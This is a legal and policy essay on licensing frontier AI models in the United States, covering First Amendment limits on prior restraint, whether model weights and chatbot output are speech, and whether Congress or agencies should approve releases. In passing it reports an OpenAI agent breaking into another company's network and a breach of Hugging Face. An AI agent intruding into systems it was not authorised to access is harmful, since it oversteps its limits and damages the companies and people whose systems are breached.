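Even if Congress delegates a licensing power properly, a court could still strike down the license requirement under the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. An AI company would argue that its model is speech, or at least a machine for producing speech. On that view, a license requirement is a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Whether a government can overcome that presumption depends largely on how it writes the law.

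### The censor and the mayor

Suppose a state wants to stop obscene films. It can prosecute a theater for showing one, but by then the public has already seen the film, and the state has to prove its case. Or it can require a license, so that the theater can't show the film until an official approves it.

A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him even though it conceded that the film would have received a license. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Justice Brennan reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, he may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but one exhibitor had waited four months just for a first ruling, and a theater that can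 easily show another film will seldom go to court.

The Court allowed film licensing only with three safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue the license or go to court.
3. The law must assure a prompt final decision by a judge.

All but one of the remaining censoring states stopped censoring films within two years, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland*. The exception, Maryland, rewrote its law to include the safeguards and kept censoring films until 1981.

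A fast procedure doesn't help much if the official can refuse for any reason. In Lakewood, Ohio, newspapers needed an annual permit from the mayor to put vending boxes on the sidewalk. The mayor had to give a reason for refusing, but the ordinance did not limit the reasons, and he could add any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit and won 4–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988).

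Brennan, again writing for the majority, saw two dangers. A newspaper that needs a permit next year may soften its criticism of the mayor this year, and no court will review this self-censorship because no permit was denied. If the mayor does deny a critic a permit, the critic will struggle to prove why, because there is no standard to judge the denial against.

The city asked the Court to presume that the mayor would refuse permits only for reasons of health, safety or welfare. Brennan answered that the rule against unlimited discretion forbids that presumption. The limits on an official's discretion have to be in the text, in a binding interpretation by a court or agency, or in a well-established practice. So an AI agency could not save a vague statute by promising to be reasonable, though a binding regulation might save it. The secret release framework that Conner describes would be very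 unlikely to save it.

The First Amendment limits a licensing agency's discretion much more strictly than the nondelegation doctrine does. In 1943, the Supreme Court accepted "public interest" as a sufficient standard for broadcasting licenses, and it relied on the scarcity of radio frequencies to reject a free speech claim. In *Lakewood*, however, Brennan used "not in the public interest" as his example of a reason for refusing a permit that places no limit on the official's discretion.

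A complete ban can be easier to defend than a license because it applies equally to an official's friends and critics. In 1948 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a police chief decide who could use sound trucks, but seven months later it let another city ban them. By the same reasoning, the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill might survive a free speech challenge more easily than the bill's charter system, whose approval rules a new department would write later.

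### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government once treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one to "export" his academic paper, his source code or his explanation in English, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. Publishing code on the internet could count as exporting it. In 1996 the government transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, under the same regulations the department used for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

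A divided Ninth Circuit sided with Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Fletcher wrote that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code can also run a machine. Fletcher rejected the argument that "even one drop" of function cancels free speech protection, because computers would soon obey spoken commands, which would then lose protection too.

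The licensing rules then failed for much the same reasons as Maryland's and Lakewood's. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a limit Fletcher thought little better than none. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. The regulations also barred courts from reviewing a refusal.

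A year later, law professor Peter Junger won a narrower victory in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed book chapter without a license, but not an electronic version containing the restricted code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that a judge should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

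These cases carry less authority than people often think. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, but never finished the rehearing because the government loosened the rules first. Other judges can still use the opinion's reasoning, but they don't have to follow it.

### Which parts of an AI model are speech?

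**Source code and algorithms.** The code engineers write to train a model is probably protected speech, at least when they share it to explain an idea. Mark and Scher (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of AI licensing. A licensing law can mostly avoid the problem by regulating training runs and finished models while leaving people free to publish code.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and no human can read them. They compare weights to object code, and report that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. But in a footnote to *Bernstein*, the court expressed no view on object code, because Snuffle, the program at issue, did not involve any. The question is open, and unreadability can't settle it, because nobody can read a music file either. A better reason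 to distinguish the two is that weights store no particular message, whereas a music file stores a particular performance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

Early rulings on whether chatbot output is protected speech point in different directions. After a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used. In May 2025 a federal judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Verfassungsblog (2025) quotes the order. The judge did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment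 Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case settled before the court decided whether the output was speech. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts the Character Technologies ruling with one in a case against OpenAI, which seemed to suggest that the First Amendment protects chatbot outputs.

Courts in 2026 have mostly ruled on related questions. In March a federal judge in California found that a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data was probably valid. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing in the law's text suggested an attempt to influence what models say. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that in September a judge blocked Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated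 images of candidates against a former legislator and his political group. That ruling protects people who use AI to speak, and it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's own answers are speech.

Courts will probably protect most chatbot answers based on the rights of the people who read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that people can have a right to receive speech even when the speaker has no right of its own (EFF, 2025). A judge can accept this argument without deciding whether a model means anything by its words.

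An AI agent's actions are different from speech, even when it acts by producing text. When an agent breaks into a company's network, for example, nobody is trying to read the text it produces. Even the free speech group FIRE says in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that an agent acting in the world may not raise the same issues as a chatbot giving information.

None of these rulings decides whether training a model is itself speech. The government would compare a training license to a building permit. Brennan wrote in *Lakewood* that a general building permit law is too blunt a tool for censorship, even though an official might occasionally use it to block an unpopular newspaper's new plant.

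A developer would compare a license requirement to Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink a publication used each year, so the tax fell on a handful of large newspapers, much as a licensing threshold based on computing power would fall on a handful of AI companies. But Minnesota only wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses in general. The government has a much better reason to single out large training runs, because computing power is at least a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be.

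### Could approval before release survive?

Mark and Scher think a license requirement could survive a free speech challenge, even if courts decide that models are speech. They distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. The classic kind forbids a particular publication, as when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The government must then show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test it almost never passes. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test to a system for classifying AI research.

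A license requirement is an administrative restraint, which can survive a free speech challenge if it has safeguards like those in *Freedman*. The government must also justify the restriction itself. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. Highway safety has counted as important, so preventing a catastrophe should too. A rule that depends on content must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary.

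Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for the stricter test. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and it did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts may accept a future and somewhat speculative harm as a compelling reason to restrict speech.

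They go too far in suggesting that a content-neutral license needs no safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which they cite, the Court did not require *Freedman*'s special procedures for content-neutral park permits, but it still required standards clear enough for a judge to apply.

The best opposing argument is that developers make expressive choices when they build a model. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* contends that these include choosing training data, fine-tuning the model, writing its standing instructions and filtering its answers. If so, requiring a model to pass a safety test before release resembles ordering someone to rewrite a book. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) adds that if outputs aren't speech, the government may decide what AI is allowed to say.

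Mark and Scher concede that safety training has poorly understood side effects and can worsen a model's political biases. A regulator that asks only for a safer model may therefore get one with different political biases. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the regulator intended the change, which is similar to Brennan's worry about the mayor.

The free speech argument is strong against a general test for "safe" or "responsible" models, and weaker against a specific one. A rule that a model must refuse to break into computer networks leaves the developer free to choose nearly everything else the model says. The evidence of danger has also changed since September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. After the breach of Hugging Face, the government can point to a real harm of the kind *Junger* requires.

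### Three licenses under these rules

A release license that depends on what a model says would be the easiest kind for a court to strike down. An agency might, for example, be allowed to refuse a chatbot for political bias, misinformation or flattery. Mark and Scher find no precedent for restricting speech because it is misinformation. California's new law on children's chatbots already restricts "excessive praise or flattery", and FIRE reasonably asks how much is excessive. That law doesn't require a license, but the same wording would do more harm in one that did, because a developer could not launch its model while disputing what the wording meant.

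A release license based on dangerous capabilities has a good chance of surviving a free speech challenge if Congress lists the capabilities. The legally safest tests cover actions, such as whether a model can take over a protected network by itself. A test of whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen is based on content, so strict scrutiny would probably apply. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. The developer would have a better argument that the government could prevent them by requiring a filter or limiting who may use the model for biology, instead of keeping the whole model off the market.

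Such a license would also make it difficult to decide who bears the burden of proof. Drug companies and reactor builders have to show that their products are safe, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor. If a court applied *Freedman* in full, Congress could not simply tell the agency to resolve doubts against the developer. A workable compromise would require the developer to run specified tests and hand over the results, then give the agency perhaps 60 days to show that the model has a listed capability.

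*Freedman* allows time limits to vary by industry and suggests early submission, so a developer could apply while still testing its model. The requirement for court review is less flexible, and the FRONTIER Act's general bar on reviewing provisional orders would be an obvious provision to challenge.

A training license based on computing power is the safest of the three. The official counts operations before the model has produced any output, so there is no message to favor or punish. But the license's conditions have to be equally neutral, such as requirements to protect the weights from theft and report security incidents. A condition on the viewpoints in the training data would make the license depend on content again, and a power to refuse any run that is not in the national interest would repeat the flaw in the rules challenged in *Bernstein*.

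Repeated applications also give officials leverage over companies. In the 1990s, software vendors told researchers that they kept quiet about the export rules because they were at the regulators' mercy. A company that needed permission for every large training run would have the same reason to keep quiet, and Anthropic's claims that the Pentagon retaliated against it make that fear understandable. Fixed license conditions and a deadline for decisions would reduce that fear.

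A computing threshold is a weak indicator of what the finished model can do. Congress could use computing power to decide who must apply for a training license, and a short list of dangerous capabilities to decide which models to hold back from release. If a court then struck down the release license, the training license could survive, as long as the statute made the two separable.

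## Should elected representatives or expert agencies make the decision?

A licensing law can satisfy every rule about delegation and free speech and still let the wrong people decide how much danger the public should accept in return for better AI. Courts mostly leave that question to politics.

### The case for experts

In the late 19th century Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, argued that American government needed a class of skilled administrators. The lawyer James Landis made a fuller case in the 1930s. Both wanted agencies run by people with technical knowledge, enough power to act and some distance from politicians. Justice Gorsuch traces this history with little sympathy in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the president's power to fire regulators.

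Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument by comparing AI to aviation. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a government power, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's, to block dangerous models or reverse their release. The power would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three risks worse. In aviation, Congress leaves it to the agency to judge whether a wing is strong enough. Amodei also thinks that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most important risks, whereas an agency can change its tests as models change.

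Having Congress vote on every model would also work badly, because the votes could easily become a formality in most years and a source of leverage in unrelated disputes in the others. If five companies each released four models a year, Congress would face 20 votes. It could find the time, but it would probably come to handle them the way the Senate handles military promotions, approving thousands a year, mostly in batches and without debate. In 2023, one senator held up more than 400 of those promotions for most of the year to protest the Pentagon's abortion policy.

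Delegation also has a democratic defense. In his 1985 article "Prodelegation", the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that voters judge a member of Congress on dozens of issues and can rarely punish the member for one vote. Voters also elect a president, whose appointees run the agencies, so broad statutes let policy respond to presidential elections without Congress having to rewrite the law.

The argument from expertise assumes that the agency has experts, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staffer, describes an administration that in June 2026 did not seem to know what a company had to do to get a model approved. According to the essay, the administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then fired that person within days. The center's staff were reportedly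 under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Discussing a proposal for mandatory tests before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that if developers may ship when a testing deadline passes, the requirement is only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up.

Gorsuch's objection would apply even to a well-staffed agency. Making policy nearly always means trading one value against another, and technical skill doesn't determine the right trade. A good tester might find that a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster and will probably help to cure several diseases. But the tester has no special authority to decide for everyone else whether the cures are worth the risk.

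### The case for a vote

John Locke wrote in 1689 that the people give a legislature the power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". Critics such as Schoenbrod add that delegation lets members of Congress take credit for a popular goal and blame an agency for the result. For example, a member who votes for "safe AI" has not taken a position on any particular risk, so voters have no position to object to.

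This argument is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A patient can refuse a new drug and a passenger can take the train, but a person who never uses AI could still die in an epidemic that a model helped to start. If the harm is irreversible, the people who bear it can't undo it by voting for a better policy afterward. Of a country's institutions, the legislature comes closest to being able to accept such a risk on everyone's behalf.

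A vote in Congress is only a rough substitute for the consent of everyone at risk. Congress doesn't represent people in Canada or Kenya, who would share the danger. A majority can also accept a risk on behalf of a minority that has refused it, as Congress did in 2002 when it approved the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site over Nevada's objection.

Protection against favoritism is the argument people pressed hardest in 2026. After the June restrictions on Anthropic, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that export controls had become a standing tool against any developer an administration finds inconvenient. Gorsuch gives an example from broadcast licensing. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who disliked a late-night host's remarks, suggested that the agency would have more work ahead if broadcasters did not act.

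Legislatures play favorites too. In the early United States, founders usually needed a special act of the state legislature to incorporate a company. Well-connected applicants got charters, some with monopoly privileges, while others waited. The states eventually passed general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met the conditions form a company, and many state constitutions now forbid special charters. A vote therefore protects against favoritism mainly when legislators write a general rule before they know who will apply. This is a good reason to be wary of Jayapal's proposal that Congress itself approve the largest AI companies, because legislators would be voting on named companies.

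Hardly anybody in Washington wants Congress to judge individual models. Members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to the administration in August 2026 that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". Senators quoted by Senator Warner's office (2026) accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that even justified interventions do harm if the standards are opaque. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The practical disagreement is about how much of the judgment Congress should make in the statute itself.

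### The case for neither

Some people think no official should approve AI models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called government approval "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He predicted that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints (Fortune, 2026).

The usual alternatives are disclosure and liability. Disclosure shows the public and other researchers what a developer has found. Anthropic supported it in 2025 as the best available policy, but Amodei now considers it insufficient because the risks have arrived. A published report doesn't stop a release, although it may give customers, insurers or legislators a reason to act.

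In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained that the threat of a lawsuit controls risk well when a company knows more about the danger than a regulator does, as AI developers do. Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, or when victims may never manage to sue. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and its financial incentive to be careful is a tenth of what it should be.

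*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds are not enough for a catastrophe, because money can't repair the damage afterward. It calls for licensing and independent testing in advance, alongside liability and financial backstops. This seems right for extreme cases. For ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, a lawsuit is cheaper than a license and probably good enough.

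Opponents of licensing also suspect the motives of the companies that ask for it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing a generic-drug approval process so expensive that no generics reach the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations as soon as his June essay appeared.

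OpenAI's changes of position don't fit a simple version of this theory. In early June it opposed any requirement for government approval, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Later that month the administration approved customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time and limited the launch to about 20 partners. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) reports that Altman had not expected such severe limits. Hugging Face was breached in July. By September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). It also endorsed required outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of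 AI models*. A large company may want predictable rules because they hurt its smaller rivals, or because it has just been subject to rules it could not predict.

Examining the rules is more useful than examining the motives behind them. Rules that apply only to companies with billions in revenue don't burden a start-up much. The suspicion that rules protect large companies from competition deserves more weight where a rule would affect models with published weights. An agency can't recall weights that people have already copied, so it may refuse to allow their publication at all. That would remove the free competitors of companies that sell access to their models. The refusal might still be justified, but the agency should have to show that the danger comes from the particular model.

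### A vote that settled little

A legislature's approval does not always settle a dispute about a dangerous technology. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a permanent store for nuclear waste. In 2002 it overrode Nevada's objection by joint resolution, at a time when the state had four of the 535 members of Congress. The United States still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste.

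The department did not apply for a license until June 2008. By then Harry Reid of Nevada was leading the Senate majority, and Barack Obama was opposing the site in his presidential campaign. In 2010 Obama's Energy Department asked to withdraw the application. A licensing board at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused, because it read the 1982 waste law as requiring a decision. The commissioners split 2–2 on whether the board was right, and the NRC closed its review anyway, citing a lack of money.

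In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to continue with the roughly $11 million it had left. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015 and found that the design met most of the requirements, but that the department lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. Congress did not pay for the hearings that had to come next.

Congress approved the site and the experts were mostly satisfied, but the project still stopped. Building a repository takes decades of funding and cooperation, so every later government has a chance to end the project. This is frustrating if the project was a good idea, but it also means an early mistake can be reversed.

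Unlike building the Yucca Mountain repository, publishing a model's weights takes an afternoon, and no later president or Congress can undo it by cutting a budget. A vote to allow publication would settle far more than the Yucca Mountain vote did, so legislators would have more reason to hear from the experts first.

### Can Congress decide in time?

Amodei compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature who needs a whole day to say hello to another of his kind. Amodei writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data center in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law.

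Congress's record in 2026 supports this. Between June and September, the government shut off two leading models, an OpenAI agent broke into another company, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that AI legislation can't be rushed. The House then had one week left before a break lasting until after the elections.

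Legislation faced political resistance as well as slow procedure. Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions, and were considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release. But Trump said that existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which suggested that he would not sign. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence. Amodei published another set of proposals at the end of November, which were also received coldly outside his company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

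Congress can legislate quickly. It passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after a poisoned medicine began to kill people, and the 1962 law less than three months after newspapers reported that the United States had narrowly avoided the thalidomide disaster. In both cases, someone had been working on a bill for years before a catastrophe made it popular. That is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI bill, but a system that acts only after people have died is poorly suited to a hazard that may be irreversible.

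Giving the decision to an agency doesn't guarantee speed. In 2022 Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Hyperdimensional argued in June 2026 that even if the administration produced a safety standard for frontier models the next day, the standard might be irrelevant by September.

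How quickly a decision goes out of date is a useful guide to who should make it. A particular test for hacking ability may last a few months. Other decisions can stay the same through many generations of models, such as whether companies need permission at all, which harms justify a refusal, and whether doubt counts against the applicant. Congress can make these decisions even though it is slow, because it needs to make them only once.

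### Can a licensing commission be independent of the president?

People who trust experts but not politicians often propose an independent commission. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes one in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Several commissioners would run it, with staggered terms and a near-equal split between the parties, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission would license training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, large data centers, and applications built on licensed models.

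For 90 years Congress could protect such commissioners from being fired over policy. The precedent was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The president could remove FTC members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

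On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. An agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases or goes to court against private parties. A commission that granted and refused AI licenses would plainly exercise executive power too.

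The ruling did not cover the Federal Reserve. In a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for the central bank's governors because of its distinct historical tradition. An AI regulator founded in 2027 would have difficulty claiming a similar tradition.

Roberts's argument is itself about legitimacy. He reasons that if one person controls the executive branch, voters know whom to blame and vote out. Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had chosen to keep some functions at a distance from party politics, and her first example was nuclear energy. She added that other safeguards lose their force without protection from removal, because a president can satisfy a rule about party balance by firing everyone from the other party.

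The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees.

How well a voting rule works depends on what happens when the commission can't act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes for any decision. If the president fires the other two, the remaining three can't decide anything. Under a law that bans release without a license, no company can then launch a model, and the industry will press the president to fill the seats. If the commission can only block dangerous models, companies can then release any model they like, which is what a president who dislikes regulation would want.

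Writing for the Court, Roberts also said that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. Congress could therefore probably set up its own testing laboratory, somewhat like the Government Accountability Office. The laboratory could measure what models can do and publish the results, but it could not grant or refuse licenses. That would suit the division between facts and values fairly well. If the president's appointees approved a model that the laboratory had found dangerous, the public would know from the published results.

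Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but worried about the consequences. Congress gave agencies broad powers partly because it thought presidents would not control them, and now presidents do. The veto makes such powers hard to take back, as he had argued in the tariff case, so he wants the Court to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. He wrote only for himself, but a vague AI licensing law would now be riskier for Congress to pass and riskier for the companies it covers.

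### What *Chadha* forbids

Congress once used the legislative veto to delegate a power while keeping control of it. Before 1940, someone who had overstayed a student visa could remain in the United States lawfully only if Congress passed a private bill naming them. These bills became a burden, so Congress let the executive suspend deportations for hardship, subject to a legislative veto. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. In December 1975 the House of Representatives reversed that suspension and five others, without debate or a recorded vote.

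In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. The House had used a legislative veto to change the legal rights of a person outside Congress, which Congress can do only by passing a law. Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law over half a century, by the count the Court gave in *Slaughter*, but the Court did not accept their popularity as a reason to uphold them.

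Justice White dissented, arguing that the ruling left Congress with a bad choice between writing impossibly detailed laws and surrendering its power to the executive. Gorsuch has a similar complaint about powers that Congress can't retrieve, but he would limit the delegation, while White wanted to let Congress delegate and then supervise.

Several forms of control are still lawful:

| Method | What happens if Congress does nothing | Example |
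|---|---|---|
| Law or joint resolution of approval | the decision has no effect | Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | the decision stands | large arms sales |
| Notice and a waiting period | the decision takes effect after the wait | nuclear cooperation agreements |
| Expiry date | the power ends | the Defense Production Act |

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override a president's restriction on a model. Since *Chadha*, Congress would have to do this through a joint resolution, which the same president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override his vetoes. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel agency rules, but Congress used it successfully only once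 in the first 20 years. It has worked mainly when a new president supported repealing a predecessor's rules.

An override vote is weakest in the case people fear most, when a president restricts a company for political reasons. Prompt review by a judge would protect the company better. Requiring Congress to approve a decision is a much stronger check than letting it override one, because either house can then block the decision by not acting. This has nearly the same effect as the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down, but it is lawful because the statute never grants the power to act without approval.

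### Combining the two

The most defensible arrangement is for Congress to write a ban and an agency to grant exceptions. Congress takes responsibility for judging these models too dangerous to release unexamined, and the agency examines them. A ban also puts the burden of delay on companies, as the Hesse court's order did in Germany, and companies have more money and lobbyists to press for a decision than the people at risk do.

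Requiring Congress to approve every change in a threshold, as Hawley's bill does, is poorly suited to falling computing costs, even though it sounds democratic. The statute could instead let an agency lower the threshold within set limits for 12 months at a time, and require Congress's approval to make the change permanent. The case for requiring a vote beforehand is stronger when an agency wants to raise the threshold, because that exempts companies from the law, and a model released before Congress votes may be impossible to recall.

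Expiry dates address Gorsuch's worry about vetoes. When a power ends on a fixed date, a president who wants to keep it needs a majority in both houses, and opponents don't need two-thirds to override a veto. But a useful power can also end by accident. A federal program that regulated security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly. An AI law should specify what happens if its powers expire. If the ban and the licensing power expire together, models go unregulated. If only the licensing power expires, the ban remains and nobody can get a license, so companies will press Congress to act.

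Specific votes in Congress make sense for rare decisions about whole categories, such as whether anyone may publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger. Congress could forbid publication until it passes a law allowing it, and the agency could recommend when to do so. Members would then vote every few years on a general rule rather than every few weeks on a company's product, and voters could hold them accountable for those votes.

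In an emergency, the executive has to act before Congress does. A statute could let the government hold back a model for up to 60 days on stated grounds and require a new act of Congress for anything longer. Courts could review the hold from the first day. The government would lose little under this limit, since the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days.
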